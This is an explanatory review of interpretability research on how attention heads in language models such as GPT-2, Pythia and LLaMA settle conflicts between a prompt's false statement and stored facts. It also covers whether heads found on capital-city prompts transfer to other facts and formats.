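# Do circuits found on single-token counterfactual fact prompts carry over to realistic knowledge conflicts?

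## Knowledge conflicts and how heads are credited with settling them

A knowledge conflict arises when a language model's prompt contains one answer to a question and the model memorised a different answer in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) produces such conflicts by putting the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" before the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The model answers London if it follows the prompt and Warsaw if it relies on its training. The desirable answer depends on the case. Facts change after training, and a user who supplies an update wants the model to use it. But a model that always follows its prompt will also repeat false statements that an attacker has inserted into a document.

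The Poland prompt is a counterfactual prompt because it asserts a false answer to a question whose true answer the model has stored (can state without help). The false sentence differs from the true one by a single word, so the clash is a substitution conflict. Several research groups have concluded from prompts like this that a few attention heads, which are components inside the model, push towards one answer or the other, and that turning these heads up or down changes the outcome. They found most of the heads on short templates with one-word answers. Documents, conversations and stories seldom look like that, so it is unclear whether the findings transfer, meaning that they hold on other kinds of prompt.

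### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The conflict studies rely on a picture of the transformer, the design behind these models, that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) laid out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. At layer $l$ it equals

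$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ that of its MLP, a small network that works on each position separately.

Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between positions. At the last token, a head assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, mixes the information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the last token's residual stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can study each head's output separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used in this work because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. L10H7 means layer 10, head 7, counting from zero.

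After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at the final position with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. To do this, it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The sum is the token's logit, or raw score. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

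Facts seem to be stored mainly in the MLPs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject of 1,000 factual statements and then restored single parts of the computation to see which brought back the right answer. At the last token of the subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability and attention only 1.6. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) nevertheless give a reason to look for the conflict in the attention heads. They set the output of whole blocks in GPT-2 XL to zero, a few layers at a time. Zeroing the early MLPs damaged the prediction and zeroing the late ones hardly affected it, whereas the last token depended on attention in the middle and late layers. On their account, the early MLPs add what the model has stored about the subject,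 the question then reaches the last token, and late heads retrieve an answer. They place the conflict in these late heads because some retrieve the answer from memory and others from the false statement.

Jin and colleagues call the two groups memory heads and context heads. In wider use, a memory head promotes the stored answer, either by recalling it or by lowering the score of the competing answer. A context head promotes the answer in the prompt.

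### Four ways of measuring a head

Since the final scores come from a sum, one can ask how much of the sum each head supplied. This is logit attribution. Let $o_h$ be the vector that head $h$ adds at the last token, and let $u_{\text{ctx}}$ and $u_{\text{mem}}$ be the vocabulary vectors of the prompt's answer and the stored answer. The head's contribution to the gap between the two answers is

$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{ctx}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{mem}}.$$

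A positive value favours the prompt's answer, and a negative value favours the stored answer. In an invented example of the arithmetic, London's vector is (2, 1, 0), Warsaw's is (0, 1, 2), and only three heads contribute. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

| Head | Vector it adds | Score for London | Score for Warsaw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
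| B | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| C | (2, 0, −0.5) | 4 | −1 | +5 |
| Sum | (1, 1, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | +1 |

London's score is one point higher than Warsaw's. Heads A and B have the same gap and both count as memory heads, but Head A raises Warsaw's score, while Head B mostly lowers London's. If Head B does so because London already appeared in the prompt, the effect is copy suppression. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) computed this gap for every head in GPT-2 small, and heads are often classified as memory heads on the basis of such a number. Distinguishing A from B requires looking at the two scores separately.

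The gap is still useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a difference between two logits is often more informative than the probability of one token. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 small was given sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John hands a drink to someone, whom the model has to name (Mary). The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because the rest went to other continuations. However, logit attribution measures only what a head adds directly to the final score, so it can miss a head that works by changing what later heads do. The dot products are also approximate, because the model rescales the sum before the final comparison.

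Ablation means removing a head's output and measuring what changes. Removing head B in the example would widen London's lead from one point to three. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names, which removes the identity of the names and keeps the rest. They also used ablation to test a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. They ablated every head outside their 26-head circuit and checked whether the model could still do the task. Ablation picks up indirect effects that logit attribution misses, though it can understate a head's importance when later components compensate for part of the loss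 (self-repair).

Boosting instead multiplies a head's contribution. In the example, doubling head B's contribution turns London's one-point lead into a one-point lead for Warsaw. The two main conflict studies multiply different quantities. Yu and colleagues multiply the head's value vector, which scales everything the head passes on, and they allow negative multipliers, which reverse its effect. Ortu and colleagues multiply only one attention weight, the one from the last token back to the false answer in the prompt. Both groups tried several multipliers and kept the one that worked best. Boosting is therefore good evidence that a head can be used to control the answer, but weaker evidence about what the head ordinarily does, because the model may never use it at that strength by itself.

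Path patching is the most selective of the four methods. It builds on activation patching, which starts, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains, from two nearly identical prompts that call for different next tokens. One copies an internal value from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and checks whether the answer moves. The trouble is that the copied value affects everything downstream. Wang and colleagues confine the effect to one route:

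1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the chosen head set to its value from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values.
3. Save what the receiving component computes in that run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiving component changed, and measure the gap between the two answers.

If the receiving component is the final output, the result is the head's direct effect, with no other head in between. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two cases that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. Component A may influence the output only through component B, or it may do so directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching separates these cases. Jin and colleagues used it to locate their memory and context heads because it keeps interference from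 other heads out of each head's score.

Each of these methods measures a head's role on a particular set of inputs, not a property of the head alone. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) explicitly treats a localisation claim as a claim that certain paths carry the relation between input and output on a given distribution of inputs. A score from capital-city prompts therefore describes the head's role only on prompts of that kind.

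### Where the prompts come from

Many of the prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues originally built to test whether editing a model's weights had changed a fact or had only taught the model to repeat a word. CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a subject, a relation, a true object and a false object. For the prompt "Wallmerod, a town in", the true object is Germany and the false one is Belgium. The facts and sentence templates come from ParaRel, an earlier collection with several hand-written templates for each relation. Meng and colleagues drew each false object from the objects that ParaRel pairs with the same relation, so a town's country is replaced with another country. Every record also includes two rewordings of the prompt and a set of prompts about similar subjects that share the true object, such as the Louvre for a record that places the Eiffel Tower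 in Paris.

The conflict studies state the false object in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Yu and colleagues followed the false statement with a reworded version, as in "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". Ortu and colleagues began the prompt with the instruction "Redefine" and repeated the false statement word for word.

Before measuring anything, Ortu and colleagues kept only records whose two answers are each a single token. They did this to simplify the implementation. The formula above needs one vocabulary vector per answer, and a multi-token answer such as "Los Angeles" doesn't have one. Its first token isn't enough to identify it, because the same token could begin "Los Alamos".

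They also meant to keep only facts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. A model that has not stored the fact can repeat the false statement without resolving any conflict. The CounterFact records do not guarantee that a model has stored the fact. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records that Meng and colleagues tested. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on six kinds of fact and found that the GPT-2 models, and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name a single book's author unaided.

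Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked the filter in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The true answer was the top prediction for 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B but only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small, so nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts did not meet the stated condition. After they filtered again, GPT-2 small had 6,098 usable prompts, while Pythia 6.9B had 10,697 and the newer Llama 3.1 8B had 13,120. Because proper filtering gives each model a different set of facts, a difference between two models may partly be due to a difference between their sets. All the sets lean towards well-known facts with short answers.

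### What "does it generalise?" can mean

The researchers who found the heads were careful about their reach. Yu and colleagues write that data from one template and one domain cannot support general statements about a head's role in arbitrary contexts, and Ortu and colleagues list the simplicity of their prompts as a limitation. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the earlier work on memory and context heads as resting on narrow datasets. But "does it generalise?" runs together four questions, and the answers can differ:

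1. Does the model behave the same way, choosing the prompt's answer about as often as before?
2. Do the same heads matter?
3. Do those heads play the same role, or does a head that promoted the stored answer now promote the other one?
4. Does the same intervention still work, with the same heads and the same multiplier?

In the invented example, some of these can carry over to a new kind of prompt without the others. Suppose London still wins by one point, but three other heads now produce that lead. The behaviour has then transferred without the heads. Or suppose head B still has a large effect, but its gap is now +2. B matters as much as before, but its role has reversed, so boosting it would help London. Finally, suppose A and B do exactly what they did, while head C contributes +9 instead of +5. The heads and their roles have transferred, but the intervention fails because doubling B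 only cuts London's lead from five points to three.

Each question also needs its own evidence. Counting answers settles only the question of behaviour. Finding out whether the same heads matter requires repeating the ablation or path patching on the new prompts, and the heads' role depends on the sign of the gap there. A fair test of the intervention applies it unchanged to the new prompts. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for making models use their context, located heads on CounterFact by path patching and then removed them on other datasets, but it chose the number of heads to remove separately for each dataset. Success would therefore show that the list of heads is useful elsewhere, but not that one fixed intervention carries over.

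Realistic conflicts differ from the templates in several ways at once. A real document seldom contains the exact sentence the model has to complete, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question alone can change how often a model chooses a given answer by tens of percentage points. A retrieved passage can also be hundreds of words long, and *CUB* records features that a one-sentence template barely has, including the answer's position in the passage and the share of competing names of the same type. Long passages can also contain arguments for the false answer. A conflict is called coherent when a whole paragraph consistently supports that answer.

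People also usually want an answer of a sentence or more, in which the decisive name may come late or span several tokens, so the scores at a single position no longer cover it. Some questions also need another reasoning step. For example, a model that accepts the false statement that London is the capital of Poland must get from London to the Thames when asked which river runs through Poland's capital, and it can't do that by copying a word from the prompt.

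The models also differ, since GPT-2 and Pythia only continue text, whereas most people use models that have been further trained to follow instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such training raises reliance on stored facts in some model families and lowers it in others. Instructions can also frame the false statement as a correction, a source to summarise or part of a story. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the same false sentences under two instructions. The models followed the document nearly 100% of the time when told to answer only from it, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata ran all five through interfaces that return text but no internal activations, so the experiment measures behaviour and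 doesn't answer the three questions about heads.

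## Heads found on world-capital questions and tested on other facts

Yu et al. and Jin et al. both searched for memory and context heads using questions about capitals, like the Poland example, but reached opposite conclusions about whether these heads carry over to other facts. Yu et al. found a single head that largely controlled the answer on capitals but didn't help on a broader set of facts. Jin et al. removed dozens of heads at once and concluded that these heads were universal, because removing them also worked on questions about languages, countries and continents.

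### Common facts and rare ones

Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts, including some with alternative names. They let the model write a full sentence and checked whether the sentence contained the false capital or the real one.

The researchers used GPT-2 and Pythia models. Pythia's training text, a collection of 210 million documents called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it and sort the prompts into ten groups, from the rarest names to the most common. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. Whatever the country, the models were more likely to give the false capital from the prompt when it was a rarely mentioned city such as Palikir than when it was a common one such as Beijing. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave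 the real capital more often, and the increase started with the most common countries.

A false capital probably has less effect for common countries because models learn common facts better. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model at intervals during training and found that it recalled frequent facts more reliably. It is harder to explain why the choice of false city matters, because that effect doesn't depend on how well the model has learned about the country.

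*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* derives one possible reason for the frequency effect from a two-layer transformer that can both recall facts and copy a word from earlier in the prompt. In a conflict, this small model gives the stored answer when

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3.$$

Here $e^{C_2}$ governs how much attention the subject receives, and $C_4$ is how strongly the subject then raises its stored answer. $e^{C_1}$ and $C_3$ are the corresponding quantities for the word in the prompt. Raising $C_2$ by one multiplies the left side by about 2.7. The coefficients depend partly on the number of training examples, so more examples of a fact would favour the stored answer. The derivation shows that ordinary training could produce the effect, but not that large models work this way.

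Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models. They used a general list of word frequencies because the training data of most of these models is private. They counted a model as showing the effect if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the share of stored answers was at least 0.3, and the gap in that share between the most common tenth of countries and the rarest tenth was at least five percentage points. Seventeen models met both criteria. In Pythia-1.4b, the share of stored answers rose from 10.8% for the rarest countries to 67.1% for the most common. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, it fell from 11.4% to 9.3%.

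They offer two explanations for the exceptions. Qwen3 may have learned even rare capitals firmly, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on only 300 billion. Alternatively, the word list may be a poor guide to Qwen3's training data. A third possible explanation, for Qwen3-14B, is that it gave the stored answer less than 3% of the time in every group, which leaves almost no room for a trend.

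The frequency effect complicates any test of transfer. If the new facts have rarer subjects, a model may follow the prompt more often even though the same heads have the same function.

### Reversing one head

Yu and colleagues looked for the responsible heads mainly in Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They drew 200 prompts evenly from the frequency groups. The model had answered half of them with the false capital and half with the real one.
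2. They ran these prompts in batches of five, measured each head by logit attribution, and listed the heads that consistently favoured one of the two answers.
3. They multiplied the value vector of each listed head by various factors, and kept the head and factor that changed the most answers in the intended direction.

The selected memory head was L15H7, with a factor of −0.7, where the negative sign reverses the head's effect. On the full set of prompts, the share of answers with the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the real capital fell from 43% to 4%. The frequency effect also vanished, so the model gave false capitals about as often for common countries as for rare ones.

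These figures overstate how often the head was making the model give the stored answer. Before the intervention, 31% of the answers contained neither city, and most of those repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Afterwards, about 10% contained neither. The share of answers with the false capital rose by 60 points, while the share with the real one fell by 39, so in net terms about a third of the rise came from prompts on which the model had not been giving the stored answer.

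More answers also began by restating "The capital of [country] is": the number rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those sentences ended with the false capital. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, though they did not test this. If they are right, part of the intervention's effect comes from getting the model to repeat a sentence rather than from blocking its memory of a capital.

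Steering the model towards its memory was much harder. Turning up L15H7 increased the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%. Turning up a context head in layer 19 was also less effective, adding 12 points to the false capital's share and taking about 20 points from the real one's. The paper suggests that the effect on memory is weak because the MLPs store the facts, so changing attention alone may not be enough to make the model recall one.

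To find out what L15H7 contributes, they examined the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a given token. They used singular value decomposition to split this product into directions ordered by strength, then listed the ten vocabulary tokens that each direction promotes most. One of the strongest directions promotes "Italian", "Italy", "pasta" and "Naples", and another promotes "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The lists for the context head had no clear theme. From these results, they concluded that L15H7 supplies geographical information and does not represent a general preference for true statements.

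That reading is plausible, but it rests on inspecting lists of words, and the choice of head favoured it. With a different sample of prompts, the same procedure found L11H11, which had a similar effect on the answers and could also have served as the memory head. Yu and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because its weights were harder to interpret.

They then applied the same heads, with the same factors, to CounterFact, whose answers include names and dates as well as places. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. The model gave both the stored answer and the prompt's answer less often, and gave other answers more often. They attribute the failure to L15H7 specialising in geography, and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) cites it as one reason to suspect that heads specialise by domain.

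The intervention did not transfer to CounterFact. This is weaker evidence about the head itself, because the researchers did no new attribution on CounterFact and so did not check whether L15H7 favours the stored answer there. Reversing the output of a head that promotes place names could disturb the answer to a question about a computer chip even if the head plays no part in the conflict. The context head is also a problem for the geographical explanation, because scaling it failed on CounterFact in the same way even though its weights showed no geographical theme.

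The change of prompt may also have contributed. The model gave most of the false capitals by repeating the false sentence from the start. It can't produce "Google" that way in "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", because the prompt has already begun the answer sentence with different words from the false statement.

### Removing many heads at once

Jin and colleagues named their method PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. To make a model rely more on its prompt, PH3 works as follows:

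1. Take prompts that the model answers with the false capital, and use path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the gap between the two answers. The second prompt in each pair has a placeholder for an unknown word instead of the false capital.
2. Rank the heads by the result.
3. Set the output of the lowest-ranked *k*% of heads to zero.

The score of head $h$ is

$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(a_c) - P(a_m)) - (P_h(a_c) - P_h(a_m))\big],$$

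where $a_c$ is the prompt's answer, $a_m$ is the stored answer, $P$ is the model's score for an answer on the original run, and $P_h$ is its score when head $h$ takes its output from the placeholder prompt. If the score is negative, the prompt's answer did better once the head could no longer see the false capital, so the head had been working against that answer. Removing such heads should help it.

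To strengthen memory instead, they start from prompts that the model answers with the real capital, hide the country in both places where it appears, and remove the heads that hold back the stored answer. They chose *k* from six values between 1 and 15, using 200 development examples. A value of 5 usually worked well, which means removing 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

Jin and colleagues ranked the heads on World Capital only, then tested head removal on four other sets. Official Language covers the language of a country or city, Country covers which country a city is in, and Continent covers which continent a country is on. For the fourth, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false sentence about a capital as a document. The table gives results for two of their eight models. The memory columns show the percentage of stored answers before and after a removal meant to strengthen memory, and the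 prompt columns show the percentage of prompt answers before and after a removal meant to strengthen the prompt's influence.

| Test set | GPT-2 XL, memory | GPT-2 XL, prompt | LLaMA2-7B, memory | LLaMA2-7B, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 59.2 → 97.9 | 40.8 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 98.1 | 53.7 → 97.4 |
| World Capital, as documents | 47.2 → 93.3 | 52.8 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 98.0 | 4.0 → 73.4 |
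| Official Language | 42.2 → 74.4 | 57.8 → 74.8 | 18.8 → 73.7 | 80.3 → 99.9 |
| Country | 37.2 → 50.9 | 62.8 → 75.7 | 52.9 → 76.9 | 46.8 → 94.7 |
| Continent | 41.5 → 53.1 | 58.5 → 66.7 | 30.9 → 90.5 | 69.1 → 99.4 |

Removing the heads raised the share of answers that LLaMA2-7B took from the document from almost zero to 73.4%, even though the heads were found on one-sentence prompts. At the low end, GPT-2 XL's use of memory on Country rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

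The paper's headline gains, 44.0 points for memory and 38.5 for the prompt, are averages over the eight models on World Capital, the same set used to find the heads. On the other relations, the average gain for memory was 44 points for Official Language, 27 for Continent and 17 for Country. Country is the only one of these sets in which every question starts from a city, while the World Capital questions start from a country. That may be why Country had the smallest gain, but the test wasn't designed to check this.

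Some of the other models did worse. In Pythia-6.9B, the use of memory on Country barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.8%. In OPT-1.3B, removing heads should have strengthened the prompt on Continent, but it cut the share of answers that followed the prompt from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of the answers then matched neither the prompt nor memory. As with L15H7 on CounterFact, the intervention damaged the answers instead of switching them from one source to the other.

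Jin and colleagues also tried PH3 on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that covers many subjects. They gave three models five retrieved passages per question, at least one of them relevant, and measured recall, or how often the answer contained the correct one. Recall rose by 6.2 points on average when they combined PH3 with an instruction to answer from the passages. PH3 alone raised it by 4.8 points, and the instruction alone raised it by 2.4. The gain is modest, but it is the only evidence in the paper that goes beyond geography. It is also indirect, because they did not select passages that contradict what the model has stored. A model can therefore improve by reading relevant passages more carefully, without any conflict to resolve.

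### Possible reasons for the disagreement

One difference is the number of heads. If some heads deal with capitals in particular and others with conflicts in general, a set of 60 is more likely than a single head to include some of the general ones. On Natural Questions, removing more heads helped only up to a point. Recall rose by an average of 2.1 points with 1% of the heads removed, 4.8 with 3% and 2.6 with 5%.

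A handful of heads can also transfer, so the number of heads can't be the whole explanation. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* introduces JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), which also takes its heads from capital-city prompts but keeps only those that help on every type of conflict in a small sample. It runs the model once to save these heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. With the number of heads fixed at five, JuICE raised the accuracy of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, from 7.7% to 75.5% on questions about book authors that followed a false statement.

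How well the heads transfer also depends on the method used to find them. Jin and colleagues compared path patching with a ranking based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each head but also pick up the influence of other heads. They ranked heads with each method on the same capital-city prompts, then removed the top heads. On Official Language, removing the heads from the gradient ranking left GPT-2 XL's use of memory almost unchanged (42.2% before, 41.5% after), while removing those from path patching raised it to 74.4%. In LLaMA2-7B, the gradient ranking did transfer, raising use of memory from 18.8% to 50.1%, though path patching raised it to 73.7%.

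But Yu and colleagues used logit attribution, not gradients, and logit attribution is more similar to this form of path patching than it looks. Both measure what a head does while the other heads stay as they are. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a forum post about a four-layer transformer, shows that later heads sometimes erase what an earlier head wrote, so attribution assigns the earlier head an effect that never reaches the output. PH3 would miss the same erasure because it freezes the later heads. However, attribution only supplied the shortlist from which L15H7 came. The final choice depended on how many answers changed when the head was scaled in a running model, where later heads could change in response.

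The remaining question is subject matter. Official Language, Country and Continent are all about places, so heads that handle only geography could pass all three tests and still fail on the Apple A5. There is independent evidence that some heads are specific to one kind of fact. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses the weights alone to work out which capital a head would promote given a country. It scores each head by the share of country–capital pairs for which the right capital is among the head's top tokens.

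Elhelo and Geva then removed the highest-scoring heads and asked for capitals without any false statement in the prompt. The share of correct answers fell from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Performance on control tasks hardly changed. They also found that a single head tends to handle more relations in smaller models, so a head found through capitals may well handle languages too.

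This evidence concerns heads that recall a fact. To strengthen memory, PH3 instead removes heads that suppress the stored answer. Those heads may simply copy words from the prompt, which requires no knowledge of geography, whether the word is "London" or "Google". If so, L15H7 could be tied to places while many of the heads PH3 removes are not.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* provides a more direct test. It applied PH3, again with heads found on capital-city prompts, to six kinds of fact in LLaMA2-7B and several models that Jin and colleagues had not used. The table shows how often three of the models answered correctly after a one-sentence false statement, before and after PH3 removed the heads.

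| Facts | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma-2b | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 22.3 → 95.7 | 15.1 → 64.3 | 61.6 → 76.2 |
| Official languages | 46.9 → 90.7 | 23.5 → 72.8 | 88.3 → 90.2 |
| Company headquarters | 1.1 → 74.0 | 0.7 → 22.4 | 3.2 → 3.2 |
| Company founders | 29.3 → 52.2 | 2.7 → 10.8 | 5.9 → 4.8 |
| Book authors | 47.0 → 92.0 | 7.7 → 4.8 | 16.3 → 16.8 |
| Athletes' sports | 9.0 → 87.4 | 18.1 → 71.6 | 15.3 → 14.7 |

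The paper describes PH3's transfer as "largely limited to closely related datasets" and gives company headquarters as an example of failure. This fits Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and to some extent Gemma-2b, but not LLaMA2-7B, where removing the heads worked on sports and authors as well as on places. On headquarters, it brought LLaMA2-7B's accuracy to 74.0%, almost the 75.2% the model achieved with no false statement. Llama 3 8B, a later model in the same family, also improved on headquarters, from 1.4% to 55.3%.

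The failures may not be due to the subject matter either. In Phi-2, removing the heads had only a modest effect even on capitals, so the ranking may have missed the important heads. In Gemma-2b, removing the heads impaired the model's recall even with no false statement in the prompt, and its accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. If the model can't recall a fact, it can't answer correctly when the prompt contradicts that fact, regardless of which heads resolve the conflict.

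Shared geographical subject matter therefore doesn't explain PH3's success in every model, and that success varies too much between models to support the claim that the heads are universal. We don't know why L15H7 failed, because its test on CounterFact changed both the subject matter and the prompt format while keeping a factor tuned on capitals. PH3's tests on other relations kept the question-and-answer format. Reversing L15H7 on the Official Language questions would show whether it works on other geographical facts in a familiar format, and running PH3 on CounterFact in Pythia-1.4b would show whether a larger set of heads succeeds where one did not. Neither paper reports these experiments. Later work has tried PH3 on other material, including coherent conflicts and the datasets in *CUB*.

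## The "Redefine" prompts in GPT-2 and Pythia

Some of the heads that PH3 removes may only copy a word from the prompt. Ortu and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that seem to do the opposite. On facts about companies, languages, places and people, these heads favour the stored answer by lowering the score of the false answer, not by raising the score of the stored one. Multiplying one attention weight in each head made GPT-2 small give the stored answer about half the time, up from 4%. Later experiments suggest that these heads also lower the score of a true answer when the prompt contains one.

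### The prompts and the models' answers

Each prompt consists of the word "Redefine", a false statement, and the same statement without its last word. In "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can continue with "Google" or "Apple". Ortu and colleagues drew 10,000 such prompts at random for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

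GPT-2 small scored the false answer above the stored one on about 96% of its prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on about 70%. The format makes copying easy because transformers usually contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and copy the word that followed it. The iPhone prompt ends with "iPhone was developed by", which appeared earlier in the prompt followed by "Google". An induction head can therefore predict "Google" without using the meaning of "Redefine".

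The models gave the stored answer more often when the two answers were similar words. Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten groups of 1,000 by similarity, measured with Word2Vec, a model that represents words as vectors. In the most similar group, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer almost 45% of the time. The trend held in all the models they tried, and larger models gave the stored answer more often than smaller ones even when the two words were dissimilar.

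They describe the trend as confusion between similar words, but it may also come from how logits are calculated. A head's effect on the gap between the two answers' logits depends on the difference between the answers' vectors. If the vectors are close, a head that raises the logit for "Google" also raises the logit for "Apple" and adds little to Google's lead. Similar pairs may also come mostly from certain kinds of fact, such as facts about languages. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

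### One prompt, layer by layer

Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the two answers through the network. This method compares the residual stream at each position and layer with the vocabulary vectors, as if the model ended there, to give each answer a provisional score. They note that it can be misleading in early layers. They also applied logit attribution to whole attention blocks, MLPs and single heads.

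The steps below trace the iPhone prompt through GPT-2 small, counting layers from zero. The numbers are averages over all 10,000 prompts, so the values for this prompt would differ.

1. The first MLP adds information about the stored answer at the subject's position. At the second "iPhone", it raises the score of "Apple" from 0.9 to 1.93. At the first "iPhone", the rise is only from 0.38 to 0.74. In these early layers, the score of "Google" is highest at the word "Google" itself.
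2. Through layer 4, the last token, "by", receives almost nothing that favours one answer over the other.
3. In the layers after that, attention heads carry information about "Google" to the last token. L7H2 and L7H10 do much of this in layer 7, and L9H6 and L9H9 do much of it in layer 9. The score of "Apple" rises too, but "Google" pulls ahead.
4. In layer 10, L10H0 and L10H10 add more support for "Google", while L10H7 lowers its score by 1.13.
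5. In layer 11, L11H10 lowers the score of "Google" by another 1.05. That layer's attention block as a whole favours the stored answer by about 0.8.
6. Both answers finish with scores of around 15, and "Google" is usually ahead.

Attention blocks added more to the gap than MLPs did in nearly every layer. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' view that late attention heads resolve the conflict. Pythia-6.9B differed somewhat, because the MLPs in its last layers supported the stored answer more.

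### Heads for and against the false answer

A small number of heads accounted for much of the gap in GPT-2 small.

| Heads | Answer they favour | Size of the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| L7H2 and L7H10 | False | Together, 75% of layer 7's large positive contribution |
| L9H6 and L9H9 | False | Together, 65% of layer 9's contribution |
| L10H0 and L10H10 | False | Among the strongest in the model |
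| L10H7 | Stored | 33% of all negative contributions in the model |
| L11H10 | Stored | 37% of all negative contributions in the model |

All the strong heads attend from the last token to the false word, whichever answer they promote. This is expected of heads that copy "Google" but more surprising for L10H7 and L11H10. If these two heads retrieved the stored answer, they should attend to "iPhone", where the information about Apple is.

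The pattern arises because L10H7 and L11H10 lower the false answer's score more than any other heads in the model, while their contribution to the stored answer's score is below the average for their layers. They resemble Head B in the invented example about London and Warsaw, which had a negative gap because it lowered London's score. Ortu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for a model to learn to lower the score of a word in the prompt than to raise the score of the right answer.

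Ablating both heads reduced the share of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The drop is only 3.5 percentage points because GPT-2 small rarely gave the stored answer, but it eliminated more than four fifths of those answers. So at their ordinary strength, the two heads matter on the few prompts where the model does not copy the answer from the prompt.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* obtained nearly the same result with a narrower change. It zeroed only the two heads' attention from the last token to the false word, and the number of stored answers fell from 412 to 65 out of 10,000. Unless Ortu and colleagues' ablation was the same operation, this suggests that the heads' influence on these prompts comes almost entirely from their attention to the false word.

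### Multiplying two attention weights

The intervention makes the same weights larger. Ortu and colleagues tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 worked best for both models. In GPT-2 small, they changed one weight in L10H7 and one in L11H10, and the share of prompts on which the stored answer won rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, they changed one weight in each of L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, and the share rose from 30% to about 50%.

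A rough calculation shows why such a small change can have a large effect. If L10H7's contribution of −1.13 comes entirely from attending to "Google", multiplying the weight by five makes it −5.65. L11H10's contribution likewise goes from −1.05 to −5.25. Together the heads then lower the score of "Google" by 10.9 points instead of 2.2, which is enough to reverse many leads. The real change will differ, because the model rescales the sum before the final comparison and L10H7's output can affect L11H10's.

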